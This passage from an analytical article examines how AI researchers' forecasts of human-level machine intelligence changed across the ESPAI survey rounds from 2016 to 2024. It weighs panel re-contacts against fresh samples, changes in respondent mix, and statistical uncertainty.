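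Combining three versions of the extinction question gives a better measure of the change. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. The margin of error on the difference is around three points with these sample sizes, so the rise is small but probably more than chance. A change in where respondents had studied could have contributed, since the median answer in 2023 was 10% among those who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in Europe or North America.

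The method of combining answers must also stay the same between rounds. Adamczewski prefers the median of people's probabilities, though he has little confidence that it is better than ESPAI's average. He also merges the questions about tasks and occupations. For 2023, these choices and a more flexible way of fitting the curves give a 50% year of 2073, compared with ESPAI's 2047 for tasks alone. A team that switched to his method between two rounds would create a far larger change than most in the series, so it would have to recalculate the earlier rounds in the same way.

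### Asking the same people again

In a panel survey, the same people answer each round, so newcomers can't cause a change in the results. LEAP is a panel, but it began only in 2025. The only evidence of this kind from the ESPAI series comes from 2019, when Zhang and colleagues recontacted all 352 people who had answered in 2016.

They received 84 replies, a response rate of 24%. After exclusions, they could match 49 people's HLMI forecasts with the ones the same people had given a little over three years before. These people got the 2016 definition of HLMI again, in the same question format. The new 2019 sample got the easier definition, based on 90% of tasks.

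| Respondents | 50% year in 2016 | 50% year in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Different people each time | 2058 | 2060 |
| The same 49 people | 2062 | 2076 |

Judging by the separate samples, opinion hardly moved, but the 49 people who answered twice pushed HLMI back by 14 years. That is a very small group for such variable answers, and the change was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.10 on one test and 0.11 on another).

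The evidence that individuals became more cautious comes almost entirely from 22 of the 49 people, who were asked for the chance of HLMI within a fixed number of years. Their median chance for the next 40 years fell from 22% to 10%, even though the 40 years now ended three years later. The other 27 were asked how many years away HLMI was. Their median answer for a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40, which moves the date from about 2063 to 2059. Tested separately, the group of 22 showed a significant change (*p* = 0.026) and the group of 27 did not (*p* = 0.86). After a correction for running two tests, the result for the group of 22 is on the border of significance.

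Forecasts for narrower milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel, show a similar contrast. The new sample in 2019 gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 milestones. Among the re-contacted people who gave their answers in years, forecasts moved later (*p* = 0.04). Part of that later shift may be due to wording, since the 2019 survey asked when AI would achieve a milestone in public and the 2016 survey asked when it would be feasible. But the new sample gave earlier dates despite the stricter wording. They may really have been more optimistic than the 2016 respondents, although with an average of only 37 forecasts per milestone, the difference could easily be due to chance.

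#### What a panel misses

Panels lose people, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. In 2019, people with first degrees from Asia were less likely than others to reply. Since they tend to expect HLMI sooner, their lower response rate should make the panel's forecast later. Consistent with this, the 49 people who stayed had given a combined date of 2062 in 2016, compared with 2058 for all respondents that year.

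That four-year difference doesn't by itself distort the measured change, because the comparison uses the same 49 people both times. The change would be misleading if the people who left changed their minds differently from the people who stayed, and the 2016 answers can't show whether they did.

Panel members also get older. Someone who was a student in 2016 may have been running a research group by 2019, and experience could have changed their forecast as much as any news about AI. Answering the survey can also change a person's forecast. The results of the 2016 round received wide coverage, so some people may have compared their own forecast with the published one and adjusted it.

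The most serious limitation of a panel in a growing field is that it includes no newcomers. Even a perfect panel of 2015 authors would have covered at most 19% of 2021 authors. It could show whether individuals had changed their minds, but it would be a poor guide to what the field believed.

A survey can get both kinds of information by drawing a new sample each round and also re-contacting people from the previous round. The new sample would describe the current field, the re-contacted people would show how individuals' views had changed, and the difference between the two groups would show the effect of newcomers and departures.

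ESPAI is now large enough to measure well how the same people's forecasts change. If 24% of the 1,714 people who forecast HLMI in 2023 answered again, the team would have about 410 pairs of forecasts. The standard deviation of the change in individual forecasts is *s* × √(2(1 − *r*)), where *s* is the standard deviation of answers in a single round and *r* is the correlation between a person's two answers. If *s* were 34 years and *r* were 0.5, the team could use 410 pairs to measure the average change to within about 3.3 years. They would have to ask each person the same question in the same format as before, instead of assigning questions at random again.

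### What probably changed in each interval

The 13-year fall between 2022 and 2023 is very hard to explain by a change in the mix of respondents. The gap between regions was 11 years, so even going from a sample with nobody trained in Asia to one with everybody trained there would move the date by only 11 years. The added venues made almost no difference. About 62% of respondents gave a usable HLMI forecast in each round, so the fall doesn't seem to come from a change in how many people skipped the question or gave up before reaching it.

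Unmeasured differences between the samples would have to be very large to explain the fall. If half of the 2023 respondents were new to the conferences and the other half still thought the same as the 2022 sample, the newcomers would have to expect HLMI 26 years earlier than the others. An influx of enthusiasts is no more plausible an explanation, because only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. If these people alone had caused the change, they would have to expect HLMI about 170 years earlier than the rest.

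Grace and colleagues found that forecasts for full automation of labour also became significantly earlier (*p* = 0.005). Forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 narrower tasks that both rounds included, although most of those shifts were not statistically significant. Researchers also had an obvious reason to change their minds, since OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two rounds. Most of the 13-year shift therefore probably reflects a real change in belief.

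The flat line between 2016 and 2022 is much harder to interpret. With 259 and 461 forecasts, the margin of error on the difference is at least five years, so opinion could have moved noticeably in either direction without showing up. The mix of respondents was also changing. If the Asian-trained share rose by seven points and the gap with everyone else was 22 years, as the 2016 figures imply, the change in the mix alone would have made the date about 1.5 years earlier. With the larger shift and wider gap of the two-region example, it would have made the date 6.6 years earlier. The date actually became one year earlier, so the change in the mix may have hidden a shift within the groups toward later forecasts, by half a year to more than five years.

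The 2019 panel suggests how this could have happened. Suppose the people from the 2016 list still made up 19% of the authors in 2022 and had moved their forecast to 2076, like the 49 people who answered twice. If the other 81% expected HLMI in 2056, the average would be 2060, as ESPAI found. The 2016 group's shift to a later date would have been hidden by more optimistic newcomers. The 19% is a maximum and the 2076 date is very uncertain, but the published results can't exclude this possibility.

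The other ESPAI questions somewhat support the idea that researchers became more cautious. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which full automation of labour had a 50% chance moved 26 years later, and the date by which HLMI had a 10% chance moved from 2025 to 2029. Grace and colleagues also report that, of the 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer rounds and three had earlier ones. The new sample of 2019 contradicts this, because it gave earlier dates for most of the same milestones. The safest conclusion is that opinion about HLMI did not change drastically in those six years, though the series doesn't show that individual researchers kept the same views.

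The five-year fall between 2023 and 2024 probably reflects a change in belief too, but the evidence is weaker. The venues were the same, and with an 11-year gap between regions, the Asian-trained share would have had to rise by 45 points to account for the whole change. If about 62% of the 1,580 respondents forecast HLMI, as in the previous two rounds, the margin of error on the difference is a little under three years, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. Having fewer frontier company staff in the sample would probably have pushed the date later, since they seem to expect rapid progress.

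The mistaken invitations in the 2024 round are the main reason to doubt that the five-year change in the 50% year reflects a change in belief, since an error in the list could account for a substantial part of it. AI Impacts could check this by reweighting the 2024 respondents to match the 2023 sample by region, employer and career stage, and publishing the 50% year with and without the weights.
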